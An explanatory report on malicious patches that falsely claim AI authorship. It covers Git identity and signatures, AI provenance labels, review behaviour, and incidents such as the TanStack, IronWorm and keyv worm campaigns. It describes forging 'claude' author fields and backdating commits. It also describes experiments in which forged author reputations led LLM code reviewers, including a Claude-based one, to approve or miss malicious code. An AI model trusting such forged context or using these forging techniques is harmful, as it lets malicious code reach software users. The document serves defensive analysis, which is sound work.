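# Malicious patches that claim to come from a trusted AI: the threat to software supply chains and the defences

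## What does it mean for a patch to be labelled as AI-written?

Most modern programs contain open-source code, which anyone may read and propose changes to. A proposed change to a program's source code is called a patch, and a maintainer is a person with the right to accept changes into a project. The software supply chain is the people, code, build systems and registries through which software reaches its users.

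Since 2025, a growing number of patches have come from AI coding agents, programs built on language models that read a codebase, edit it and submit the result. Many of these patches carry an AI provenance label, which is a statement, verifiable or not, that a particular model or agent wrote the patch. The label might be an author's name, a line at the end of the description or a cryptographic signature, and some of these are far easier to fake than others.

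The label becomes a security problem when it changes how people review the patch. Maintainers are short of time, and many are volunteers. If they look less closely at a patch because a well-regarded model seems to have written it, an attacker has a reason to put that model's name on harmful code.

### One bug fix, from proposal to installation

Suppose a small date arithmetic library crashes on 29 February. A user named Dana runs into the crash, asks an AI agent for a fix and gets back three changed lines and a test.

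Dana records the change with Git, the version-control system that nearly all open-source projects use. The record, called a commit, holds the changed files together with an author name, an email address, a date and a message explaining the change. Git copies the name and address from the settings on Dana's machine and doesn't verify them.

She uploads the commit to her copy of the project on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, and opens a pull request, which asks the project to accept one or more commits. GitHub checks that she is logged in to the account she is using. Automated tests then run against the change, but they will catch little except a fix that breaks something the project already tests for.

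Next a maintainer reads the three lines, maybe asks why the test covers only one year, and approves the patch. Nobody else who handles the patch is likely to check whether it is correct or does something its description leaves out. The maintainer largely decides how closely to look. Fast-tracking means giving a patch less or quicker review because of who supposedly wrote it.

Once the maintainer merges the pull request, the fix becomes part of the project's main code. A build system packages that code and uploads it to a registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. The registry checks that the uploader has permission to publish under that package's name. Some registries also scan for malware, but nobody there reads every release. An installer then fetches the library, usually because another program needs it, so the user may not know the library exists. The installer can check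 that the download matches the registry's copy.

The checks after the merge therefore mostly guard against someone swapping or altering the package on its way to users. Harmful code that the maintainer has approved will pass through them intact.

### Names, hashes and signatures

A commit on GitHub has two identities that are easy to confuse. One is the name written in the commit, which is free text. The other is the account that uploaded it, whose owner had to log in. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits*, the site links a commit to a user by matching the email address in the commit to one on the user's account. This link gives the user no access to the project, but it puts their name beside a commit they may never have seen.

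ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* examines, field by field, an impostor commit that carried the name and email address of Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the web company Vercel. GitHub therefore displayed Rauch's picture and linked to Rauch's account. The commit's message imitated a routine bug fix, complete with a fake pull request number. The commit was also visible at a web address belonging to actions/checkout, a component that many automated builds use, although no maintainer had merged it. GitHub stores a project and everyone's copies of it together, so a commit in any copy can appear under the original's address. The visible warning was that the commit had no signature. It was dated 9 January 2026, but the date is free text too, so it may be false.

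One field in that commit, its hash, was sound. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data changes the hash. Git computes the hash from the whole commit, including the files, the author's name, the date and the message, so two people who hold the same hash can be confident that they hold the same commit. But the hash doesn't show whether the author's name is true, because Git computes it from whatever name the commit contains.

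A public-key signature ties the commit to someone. Dana would generate a pair of linked keys, keep the private one secret and publish the other. Her computer uses the private key to compute a signature over the commit, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that content. GitHub runs this check itself and, according to its *About commit signature verification*, gives the commit a "Verified" badge if the signature passes and marks it "Unverified" if it fails. A commit with no signature gets no mark unless someone has turned on vigilant mode, a stricter display.

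So a forged commit looks the same as an ordinary unsigned one. ramimac.me lists AI co-authorship, automated bots and merges that discard signatures among the normal reasons for a commit to be unsigned.

### The forms a label takes

| Form of label | Who can write it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Author field of the commit | Whoever makes the commit | Nobody |
| "Co-authored-by" or "Assisted-by" line in the commit message | Whoever makes the commit, or their tool | Nobody |
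| Text in the pull request | Whoever opens the request, or their tool | Nobody |
| Name of the account that opened the pull request | Whoever controls the account | GitHub, at login |
| Signature on the commit | Whoever holds the private key | GitHub, or anyone with the public key |
| Attestation | The system that signs it, often a build service | Anyone whose tools look for it |

The "Co-authored-by" line is probably the label that most developers have seen. It was first used to credit human collaborators, and GitHub's *Creating a commit with multiple authors or on behalf of an organization* describes it as a line that the committer adds to the commit message. Claude Code, the coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, adds one by default with the name of the model in use, such as Claude Sonnet 5. It also adds a "Generated with Claude Code" line to pull requests. According to Anthropic,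 the user can reword or remove both.

The default label can be slightly misleading even when nobody has changed it. Some people run Claude Code with another company's model. When the program can't match that model to any Claude model, it lists "Claude Code" as the co-author, so a patch written by another company's model can carry the name of Anthropic's product.

In spring 2026 a much larger batch of false labels appeared, also with no attacker involved. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, can credit GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, as co-author of a commit. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that this feature was off by default in March and that a change on April 16 switched it on for all commits. Developers who had not used Copilot, some of whom had turned the AI features off, found "Co-authored-by: Copilot" on their own work and complained on public forums. Microsoft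 reversed the default in version 1.119, and TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow* reports that the editor now adds the credit only for users who choose it. Commits from those weeks presumably still carry the line, because changing a commit's message changes its hash and most projects avoid rewriting their history.

Copilot also has a cloud agent that works on GitHub's servers and submits its own commits, with much stronger labels. Copilot is listed as the author and the person who set the task as co-author. Since March 2026, each commit message has also linked to the log of the session that produced the commit (GitHub, *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, 2026). These labels are still only text, and anyone could type something similar, but the log is stored on GitHub's servers, where a reviewer can open it and compare it with the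 patch. As far as GitHub's announcement shows, this comparison is not automatic.

In early April 2026, two weeks after adding the log link, GitHub began signing every commit its Copilot cloud agent makes, so that users could trust it was "genuinely made by the agent and hasn't been tampered with" (*Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, 2026). Copying Copilot's name into the author field does not produce a verified signature, because GitHub verifies a bot's signature only when the request is authenticated as that bot and contains no custom author information.

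An account name appears in more places than the other forms of label. When a project generates release notes on GitHub, the notes list the merged pull requests and who made them. Since June 2026, they have credited changes from Copilot's cloud agent to both the person and Copilot, as in "by @monalisa with @copilot" (*Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests*, 2026). People who never look at a commit may well read the release notes.

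An attestation, which comes at the far end of the route, is a signed statement about how a piece of software was made, such as which system built it from which source. A user can learn from one that the date library's package came from a particular commit, but not who or what typed the code in that commit, because a build service has no way to detect that.

### Four claims in one line

A reader who sees "Co-authored-by: Claude" under a patch may take away up to four different things.

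1. Origin: this model produced the text.
2. Request: this person asked for it.
3. Integrity: the text has not changed since.
4. Safety: the change is safe.

Some of these can be true while others are false, even when everyone is honest. Suppose Dana tidies one of the agent's three lines before committing. The model produced most of the text and Dana asked for it, but the text has changed, and the label is the same as if Dana had left it alone.

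Now suppose Dana signs the commit with her own key. GitHub shows the Verified badge beside a message that names Claude. The signature establishes that the holder of Dana's key signed this exact content, including the line about Claude, and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't establish that the line is true. The badge would look the same if Dana had written the fix by hand and added the line as a joke.

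The cloud agent's signature is stronger evidence, because the agent's operator applies it rather than the person who benefits from the label. It is good evidence that the patch came from the agent and has not been altered since it was signed. The co-author line and the session log support the claim about who asked for the patch.

None of this shows whether a patch is safe. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, studied a 21,000-line program for which Claude models wrote all the code and tests over 25 sessions. In 14.3% of the instances when the AI generated code, its own tests later caught a real error. Those errors were removed before any commit, so the figure doesn't estimate how many faults reach a reviewer. But code truthfully labelled as AI-written can depend on later testing to make it usable, and the label doesn't show whether that testing happened.

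### How common labels are

Labelled commits are now routine. The best count comes from *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026), which searched three snapshots of World of Code, a research archive covering more than 180 million Git repositories, from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026. The study looked for four kinds of trace: commits from an agent's own account, telltale text in commit messages, suffixes such as "(aider)" that some tools add to the author's name, and project configuration files for particular agents.

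The October 2025 snapshot contained 1,127,201 commits from Copilot's agent, 850,157 from Claude Code and 209,911 from Google's agent Jules. A separate count for December 2025 to April 2026 gave 886,122 for Claude Code and 215,804 for Jules. Labelled commits from all agents combined peaked at more than 320,000 a month. Among the 315,426 projects with at least one labelled commit in the later period, the labelled share of non-bot activity rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March.

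A search only for commits from Claude's own account would have found 28,154 in the October snapshot, or 3.3% of what the combined methods found. Nearly all the rest were identified by text in their commit messages, which anyone can write and nobody checks.

Khosravani and Mockus checked 495 detections by hand. Account matches were right every time. Message matches were right 75% of the time in the October snapshot and about 90% in the April one. Some errors in the author-name searches came from people named Claude. Manual checking can catch accidental matches, but a well-made forgery would probably still be counted as an AI commit.

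It is much harder to say how much AI code has no label. The census gives only a lower bound on the total. Copilot leaves few traces when used inside an editor. In the December 2024 snapshot, 92,276 projects had a configuration file for it, but fewer than 0.5% of commits showed traces of it. The code editor Cursor left no trace in commits. A separate dataset includes 814,522 pull requests opened by OpenAI's agent Codex, but the census found only 843 of its commits. Khosravani and Mockus attribute this to squash merging, in which the maintainer combines a pull request's commits into a single new one and the agent's name is lost.

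To get around missing labels, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, applied a trained detector to the code of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. They concluded that AI already wrote a substantial fraction of new code, mainly tests, documentation and boilerplate. But their examples of human code all date from 2008 to 2010, so the detector may partly have learned to tell old code from new. I would not rely on the exact proportions, but the overall finding agrees with the census, so a missing label is very weak evidence that a person wrote the patch.

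### The threat

In this attack, someone attaches the name of a trusted model to a malicious patch that would not win a maintainer's trust on its merits. They hope the maintainer will infer from the false label that the patch is safe. This works only if the attacker can write the label, the project doesn't check it, and a person or automated rule reviews the patch less strictly because of it.

Several related problems involve AI and bad patches but no forged label. An agent may write a vulnerability by mistake, or an attacker may trick a real agent into writing one. In both cases the label is true, so even a perfect system for checking labels would let the patch through. An attacker who steals a maintainer's account doesn't need to claim that an AI wrote the patch.

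The first two conditions are easy to meet wherever a project relies on text in a commit message or pull request. The third depends on how people read the label, and not everyone reads it as a recommendation. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* asks contributors to mark AI help with an "Assisted-by" line. The kernel developer Brauner, in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, proposed cutting the model's name and version from that line, on the grounds that the shorter form still gives reviewers a "careful review" signal. A forged label helps an attacker only if the model's name makes a maintainer review the patch less carefully.

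## Do patches labelled as AI-written get easier review?

There is little direct evidence on whether patches labelled as AI-written get easier review. A good test would give maintainers the same patch with and without a model's name on it, then compare how long they spent reviewing it and what they missed. Most of the available evidence is instead about how maintainers handle bug reports from AI companies, what they say about AI-written patches, and how automated reviewers respond to the names of human authors.

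None of the projects in this evidence has a formal fast track for patches from a named model. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company could have such a rule without outsiders knowing, and a tired maintainer may skim a patch because it is labelled "Claude", even if no rule exists.

### Reports from the large laboratories

The best reason to expect easier review is that AI tools have become much better at security work, so a maintainer whose last ten reports from one model were all sound might reasonably check the eleventh less carefully. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), maintainers used to get "mostly slop" from language models and now get high-quality bug reports. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit), language models' scores rose from under 20%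 at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Anthropic sells these models, so it isn't a neutral judge, but a reader quoted in LWN's *Comments on "Large language models for patch review"* (2025) pointed out that Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl and a well-known critic of AI slop, had recently praised AI code analysis.

Anthropic publishes running totals for Project Glasswing, a programme it launched in April 2026. Partner organisations use the model Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic uses its models to scan open-source projects. In the main process for open-source findings, one of six outside security firms reproduces the problem, judges its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy, the reports include suggested fixes where possible. Anthropic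 sends other reports without the outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

Anthropic gave these totals for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
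| Answered by a maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

About 12% of the 5,087 reported vulnerabilities had a patch. This seems inconsistent with the idea that projects accept anything with Anthropic's name on it, but patches naturally lag behind reports. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that serious bugs took an average of two weeks to patch, and that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to design fixes.

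The totals also don't show how many model-written patches a project accepted or how closely anyone read them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a finding as patched if any patch lands after the report, whoever wrote it, and as acknowledged if a maintainer has replied.

Outsiders dispute the totals too. The security company VulnCheck, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), found only 15 new fixes between early September and early November, a period in which Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates. VulnCheck used Anthropic's public ledger, which covers only part of the programme. Anthropic's own patch total gives about 208 new fixes, measured from the 421 that Garrity (2026) found in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's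 numbers and found it only partly correct.

VulnCheck's evidence from curl is more informative. On 5 November the curl team received one email reporting 45 claimed vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Anthropic's analysis rated one as medium severity and the other 44 as low, and many came with a suggested patch. Four days later, by VulnCheck's count, curl had published 34 of the reports. Its maintainers had decided that 19 of these were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet judged the other nine.

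Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the 25 findings they ruled on, although the programme's outside firms confirm 94.2% of what they review. The two rates measure different things. The firms count a bug as real even if someone has already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, whereas curl was deciding whether each bug counted as a vulnerability. The firms also hadn't checked the findings sent to curl. Still, the maintainers clearly didn't accept findings just because they came from a well-known laboratory.

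The curl reports came through a service that Anthropic opened in October. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page calls it an "optional fast track". The service delivers reports faster because nobody at Anthropic or the outside firms reviews them first, so the phrase is not evidence that maintainers review them more leniently. By the time the service opened, Anthropic had found over 29,000 candidates and people had reviewed about 6,000. Projects opt in, so they know what they are getting, but Anthropic's name now appears both on reports that a person has checked and on reports that nobody has. A maintainer who learned to trust the checked reports would be wrong to extend that trust to the unchecked ones.

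The laboratories' patch-writing tools leave the decision to merge to a person. *Claude Security*, Anthropic's product for companies scanning their own code, puts each proposed fix on a separate branch for someone to inspect, and Anthropic promises that "Nothing ships without your approval". In its first three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. This is far faster than the open-source patching, and Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. The figure doesn't show whether anyone trusted a patch more because it was labelled as AI-written.

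Other companies are doing similar work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Google has Big Sleep, which looks for vulnerabilities, and CodeMender, which also writes patches. OpenAI launched its equivalent, Aardvark, in late 2025, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic adds AI vulnerability scanning to Claude Code*.

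The pressure to take shortcuts is growing. By 29 October 2026 the CVE programme, which catalogues publicly known vulnerabilities, had published 88,601 records for the year, 125% more than by the same date in 2025. According to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, many of these affect open-source projects, where mostly unpaid volunteers assess the report, write the fix and release it.

### Maintainers who look harder

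Maintainers who discuss AI-written patches in public mostly sound wary of them. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the Linux kernel's documentation, described a newcomer who sent a large pile of machine-generated patches to the memory-management documentation. Reviewers asked sharp questions and got no reply. Kernel developers want to know that a contributor will stay around to fix any problems a change causes. Someone who had written many pages by hand would have cared enough to defend them, but someone who generated them may not care about them or understand them.

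A participant in the same thread had nearly the opposite complaint, that the memory-management part of the kernel would simply accept this kind of submission unless individual sub-maintainers pushed back. This is a rare first-hand report of light review, but it describes a general habit of accepting submissions, unrelated to a trusted model's name. The participant worried that bad actors could exploit that habit.

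Some maintainers go much further than wariness. In the LWN discussion, a commenter posting as alx.manpages defended a draft project policy that would ban AI tools and said "AI tools should be considered adversarial". The commenter argued that AI output is much harder to review than a person's honest work, and about as hard as a malicious person's, because errors can turn up anywhere and look plausible. Others replied that compilers give false warnings too and nobody bans them, and that the draft was so broad it would stop people reporting real bugs they had found with AI. These are fair criticisms of a ban, but they don't really answer the point about review, because a compiler's false warnings are repeatable and a reader can learn to recognise them.

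If a label attracts suspicion, honest people also have a reason to leave it off. Someone replying to Corbet predicted this for the kernel's "Assisted-by" line. Corbet answered that many people were already not using it, often because they didn't know the rule existed. Even people who knew the rule could have trouble following it, because one of the kernel's patch-checking scripts at the time wrongly flagged the line as containing a bad email address.

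Comparing how often projects merge pull requests from agents and from people can't isolate the effect of the AI label. Agents' merge rate could be lower because of worse patches, dislike of the label, or contributors who never answer questions, and it could be higher because people give agents easier jobs. The pull requests attributed to people would also include a good deal of unlabelled AI code. Isolating the label's effect would require showing reviewers the same patch with only the name changed, which researchers have so far done more thoroughly with machine reviewers than with human maintainers.

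### Automated reviewers

Many projects now use a language model to flag problems in pull requests, and some let it approve changes. In April 2026 the security company Manifold Security showed that an unverified name can mislead such a reviewer. It put a trusted developer's name on a malicious commit, and a reviewer built on Claude approved the change without independently checking it, SC Media reported.

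The result is narrow because the researchers had set up the workflow to approve changes from recognised industry figures automatically, so Claude was following a bad rule as well as believing a false name. The forged name also belonged to a person rather than a model. Still, the demonstration is the closest example here of a working reputation-based fast track, and a single forged name defeated it. Dropping the rule would have stopped the attack, and tying the rule to an authenticated account instead of the author field would have stopped this version of it.

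Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, ran a much larger test without any approval rule. They gave eight models the same code and changed only the information around it. In some trials they attributed the code either to a highly regarded author or to a novice. In others they reworded the task, or told the model that an earlier check had passed or failed. They used 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions with 435 harmless counterparts, plus 970 vulnerable samples in Python and 1,242 in Java.

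The main measure was recall, the share of vulnerable samples that a model flags. The table gives the difference in recall between the novice and the highly regarded author, in percentage points, for C and C++. A positive number means the model flagged more vulnerable samples when the code was attributed to a novice.

| Model | Reputation for security | Reputation for other work |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | +12.6 | +20.9 |
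| LLaMA 3.3 | +17.6 | +45.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +16.9 | +17.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +21.6 | +11.2 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +23.5 | +25.5 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4.4 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 (not significant) | −0.4 (not significant) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | 0.0 (not significant) |

Attribution strongly affected the five models with downloadable weights and had much less effect on the three commercial ones. Claude's tiny average somewhat understates the effect, because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. In the security version, Claude missed 12 flaws only when the code was attributed to an expert and 15 only when it was attributed to a novice. GPT 5.2 caught more flaws in code attributed to a security expert.

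In the security version, the gap came mostly from trust in the expert rather than distrust of the novice, a distinction that matters for fast-tracking. Compared with a prompt that named no author, naming the expert cut recall by 7 to 17 points in the two LLaMA models, Mistral and DeepSeek, while naming the novice raised it by at most 7 points.

The extra suspicion of novices did not make the models better reviewers either. Across all three kinds of context, each additional point of recall came with about one additional point of false alarms on harmless code. The context changed how readily the models called code vulnerable without improving their ability to tell good code from bad. The researchers checked nine flaws that GPT 5.2 caught only with the expert's name attached, and found that it had identified the actual problem in two. The author's name also had about twice as large an effect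 on flaws that require following a program's logic as on those with a recognisable pattern, so automated review was least dependable for the flaws where a careful human reader is most useful.

Averaged over models and languages, the author's name had the weakest influence of the three, shifting recall by 18.4% of its normal level, compared with 23.5% for the result of an earlier check and 33.2% for the phrasing of the task. People who read an AI's verdict first may be influenced in a similar way. One LWN commenter advised looking over a patch before opening the AI's review, to avoid being too influenced by it.

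Shahriar and colleagues then simulated an attack on a code-review system, using forged information about the patch. They counted only flaws that the model had caught when it saw only the code. A forged author made the models miss between 4% and 33% of these flaws, and all three influences combined made them miss between 16% and 97%. Telling the models to disregard such information helped some of them a lot. The most explicit warning cut GPT 5.2's miss rate for the combined attack from 33% to 9% and Gemini's from 45% to 6%. But it left all five open models at 39% or more, and Claude's rose from 16% to 25%. Having the model review the code once without seeing its author or description is probably a more dependable remedy, since the models had caught all of these flaws from the code alone.

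The study used single functions in a simulated system, and newer models have since replaced several of those it tested. It also didn't test code that named an AI as its author. A reviewing model might treat a patch labelled "written by Claude" like an expert's or a novice's, or it might ignore the label. The mixed results for human names give little basis for guessing which.

### What a label is worth

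Suppose a maintainer is deciding whether to trust a label more than its absence. What matters is how often malicious patches carry the label compared with honest ones:

posterior odds of malice = prior odds × P(label | malicious) / P(label | honest)

The prior odds are the odds that a patch is malicious before the maintainer looks at the label, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. P(label | malicious) is the share of malicious patches that carry the label, and P(label | honest) is the share of honest patches that do. If the two shares are equal, their ratio is 1 and the label doesn't change the odds.

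The numbers that follow are invented. Of a million patches, 100 are malicious, or 1 in 10,000. Honest contributors put the label on 20% of their patches, which comes to 199,980.

| Situation | Malicious patches with the label | Chance that a labelled patch is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody rewards the label | 20 of 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Projects fast-track an unchecked label | 80 of 100 | about 1 in 2,500 |
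| The label is checked and hard to obtain | 1 of 100 | about 1 in 200,000 |

In the first situation, attackers use the label as often as everyone else, so it doesn't indicate whether a patch is malicious. In the second, attackers have noticed that the label gets patches reviewed faster, and 80% of them use it. This raises the odds that a labelled patch is malicious fourfold. Only about 1 in 40,000 unlabelled patches is malicious, so a project that fast-tracks labelled patches gives the safer group the more careful review.

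Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a full review catches 90% of malicious patches and a quick one catches 50%. If every patch gets a full review, 10 of the 100 malicious patches get through. If the project fast-tracks labelled patches, 18 get through before attackers react, and 42 get through once 80 of the 100 carry the label.

An unchecked label loses its value in this way because an attacker can add it as easily as anyone else. Honest contributors mostly have the label because their tool adds it or their project asks for it, so the share of them using it won't change much when projects begin to review labelled patches more lightly. Attackers gain far more from a light review and can start using the label at once. A maintainer might have good evidence for trusting the label, such as two years of records in which labelled patches caused no trouble. But those records would be out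 of date once labelled patches got lighter review, because they come from a time when forging the label gained an attacker nothing.

If a project reviews patches labelled as AI-written more strictly, attackers will drop the label, and so will some honest contributors. Suppose 5% of honest patches and 1% of malicious ones still carry it. A labelled patch is then about a fifth as likely as the average patch to be malicious, because mainly scrupulous people still use the label. But the project can't relax its review of labelled patches, because attackers would start using the label again.

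A checked label can stay informative if it is harder for attackers to get than for honest contributors. In the third situation, only 1% of malicious patches get it, so the odds that a labelled patch is malicious fall twentyfold. Fast-tracking would then let through about 10 malicious patches, barely more than if every patch got full review. A missing label would mean very little, because most honest patches lack one too. It would raise the chance of malice only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 8,100.

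This result depends on only 1% of malicious patches carrying the label. Even if a signature is impossible to forge, an attacker may easily obtain one by getting the real agent to produce and sign the harmful patch. If half of malicious patches got the label this way, a labelled patch's odds of being malicious would be two and a half times the starting odds, even though every signature was genuine. The label stops being evidence that a patch is honest once 20% of malicious patches carry it, because 20% of honest patches carry it too.

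## Has malicious code been submitted under an AI's name?

In three campaigns between May and August 2026, malware or its operators put the name "claude" on malicious commits. None of the published evidence suggests that the name got the code accepted. At TanStack, the attacker exploited an automated check that ran before anyone reviewed the change. In the other two campaigns, the attackers already had stolen access to the projects they altered.

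A forged AI label could help an attacker by persuading a maintainer to accept a patch, or by stopping people from noticing a malicious commit already in the codebase. One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the code would still have got in under an unknown person's name.

### Forged human and bot names

Attackers forged the names of people and bots for years before they forged Claude's. On 28 March 2021, two malicious commits appeared in the source code of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. One was under the name of Rasmus Lerdorf, who created PHP, and the other under that of Nikita Popov, one of its main developers. The attacker presented the change as a typo fix, but it would have let outsiders run their own code on any site using that version. Other developers spotted it within hours, before any release included it. The attacker could already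 write to the repository. Popov first told PHP's mailing list that someone had probably broken into the project's Git server, but later thought a leak of its user database was more likely.

Dependabot is GitHub's bot for updating the outside packages a project relies on. The security company Checkmarx reported in September 2023 that attackers had used stolen access tokens that July to add malicious commits under Dependabot's name to hundreds of repositories. The commits sent the projects' secrets to the attackers and altered the projects' JavaScript to capture passwords typed into web forms.

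In March 2025 an attacker used a stolen token to tamper with tj-actions/changed-files, a component that more than 23,000 projects used in their automated builds. The malicious commit carried the name of Renovate, a bot that updates software dependencies. The attacker redirected the component's existing version tags to this commit, so builds began using it without anyone merging it. The security company StepSecurity noticed the attack because builds were making unexpected network connections.

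All three attackers already had write access to the projects, so they would have got their code in under any name. A familiar name could only make the commits look more ordinary to someone who found them later.

### TanStack, 10–11 May 2026

TanStack is a group of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. One of its packages gets more than 12.7 million downloads a week, according to Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026). The times below are in UTC and come from TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026).

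| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 May, 23:29 | The attacker makes a malicious commit in a copy of the project, with "claude" as its author |
| 11 May, about 10:49 | An outside account opens a pull request |
| 11:11 | The malicious commit becomes part of the pull request, and an automated check runs it |
| 11:29 | The check saves tampered files to a shared cache |
| 11:31 | The attacker empties the pull request and closes it |
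| 19:15 | A maintainer merges an unrelated fix, which starts the release system |
| 19:20–19:26 | The malware publishes 84 versions of 42 packages |
| About 19:50 | An outside researcher posts a detailed public warning |
| About 21:00 | TanStack starts marking the versions as deprecated |

The automated check measured how a proposed change would affect the size of TanStack's packages. To do this, it built the proposed code, which meant running it, without a maintainer's approval. The attacker's code left tampered files in a cache, which later builds reuse to save time. Nearly eight hours later, the release system loaded those files, and the malware in them stole the short-lived credential that the system uses to publish to npm.

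TanStack's main workflow for testing pull requests was better protected because it needed a maintainer's approval before it would run a new contributor's code. Nobody gave that approval, and no maintainer merged the malicious commit, which was in the open pull request for only 20 minutes. Claude's name was most likely to reassure someone at the approval step, but the attack didn't depend on that and would have worked equally well under a made-up human name.

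The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), notes that the attacker needed only the ability to copy TanStack's repository and write to the copy, not permission to write to the original. Anyone with a GitHub account can copy a public project and change the copy.

Accounts differ slightly on how quickly people caught the attack. They caught it within 20 minutes, according to TanStack's summary, and InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) gives roughly the same figure. But in TanStack's timeline, the public warning came half an hour after the first malicious release and 24 minutes after the last. Automated scanning flagged all 84 versions within six minutes of publication, according to Snyk. TanStack had no alerts of its own and learned of the attack from outsiders.

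Nobody says the attack was discovered because of the false name. TanStack thinks it was lucky that the malware broke the release tests, because this made the attack easier to notice. It thinks a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

The remedies were also unrelated to the author's name. According to TanStack's analysis, fixing any one of three weaknesses would have stopped the attack: a check that ran strangers' code in a trusted setting, a cache that this check shared with the release system, and a publishing credential that any code in the release job could take. That evening TanStack rebuilt the check and emptied its caches. heise online's *After cyberattacks* (2026) reported that TanStack later considered restricting pull requests.

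By then the damage had spread well beyond TanStack, because the malware was a worm. It stole credentials from computers that installed an infected package, then used them to publish infected versions of other packages. In *Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, written for the security company Aikido, Silva counted 373 malicious versions of 169 packages, including packages from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was also a victim. According to its *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*, outside investigators found no evidence of tampering with the code the company delivers to users.

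The worm used Claude's name a second time. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) describes how it could store stolen data on GitHub in commits with "claude" as the author and a message about updating dependencies, on branches whose names imitated Dependabot's. The commits served to get data out, and the worm did not need anyone to merge them, so the false name could only make them look unremarkable to someone browsing the repository.

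### IronWorm, reported 3 June 2026

Researchers at the software company JFrog found IronWorm through the npm account of a developer who works on WeaveDB, a decentralised database. They noticed that the account had republished all its packages within a short period, and that each new version ran an unfamiliar program during installation. JFrog's analysis, *IronWorm* (2026), reports that the program stole passwords, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets, then used the stolen access to spread.

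The program also contained author names and commit messages to use in its commits. The researchers searched GitHub for one combination, "claude" with a message about fixing minor style warnings, and found 14 commits. In all, they counted 57 backdated malicious commits across nine GitHub organisations and accounts. Every victim they identified had received the version of the attack that used Claude's name.

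These commits used the false name for a small change that made a project's build or installation settings run a planted program. According to JFrog, the name helps because a change like this looks more natural coming from an AI coding assistant, so a reader might take it for routine automated work.

The malware gave each commit the date of the project's latest genuine commit to make it inconspicuous in the history. But in one project, untouched for over a decade, this made Claude appear to have written code about 13 years earlier, long before the model existed. GitHub's activity log showed that the commits were only a few days old and had come from the WeaveDB developer's account, not from anything called "claude". The forged author and date were free text, as in the impostor commit in Guillermo Rauch's name.

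The malicious packages were marked as deprecated within a day of the attack's start. Most of the commits soon disappeared from GitHub, but some stayed visible. The full extent of the attack may be larger than the public count. The compromised account had made about 4,500 contributions to private projects that month, which outsiders can't inspect.

Again, the code got in because of the access the malware had, not because of the label. The malware had the developer's credentials and pushed commits straight into projects that the developer could already change. It could have used any name, including the developer's own. The attacker may have chosen "claude" to make the commits less suspicious. Developers may well be alarmed by a commit in their own name that they don't remember making, but they might assume that an AI assistant's commit came from a session they had forgotten. This is a guess,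 and JFrog doesn't report that anyone reacted this way.

A rule that every change needs a second person's approval could have blocked direct pushes like these, provided the stolen account couldn't switch the rule off. But the false name could then have influenced the reviewer, which was unlikely when changes were pushed directly. For projects that may already be affected, JFrog recommends looking for backdated commits, unexpected build settings, and commits by "claude" or familiar bots outside their normal context.

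### keyv and cacheable, 4 August 2026

The largest of the three campaigns began when an attacker took over the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintains keyv and cacheable, two families of JavaScript packages for storing data. Few developers install these packages deliberately, but many popular tools depend on them. Keyv alone had over 600 million downloads in the previous month, according to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026). The attacker published malicious versions of ten packages in about 40 minutes, and the worm inside them then spread through other people's credentials.

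Researchers disagree about how far it got.

| Who counted | When | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Wiz | 4 August | Over 400 packages |
| Elastic Security Labs | August, while the attack was under way | Over 400 packages |
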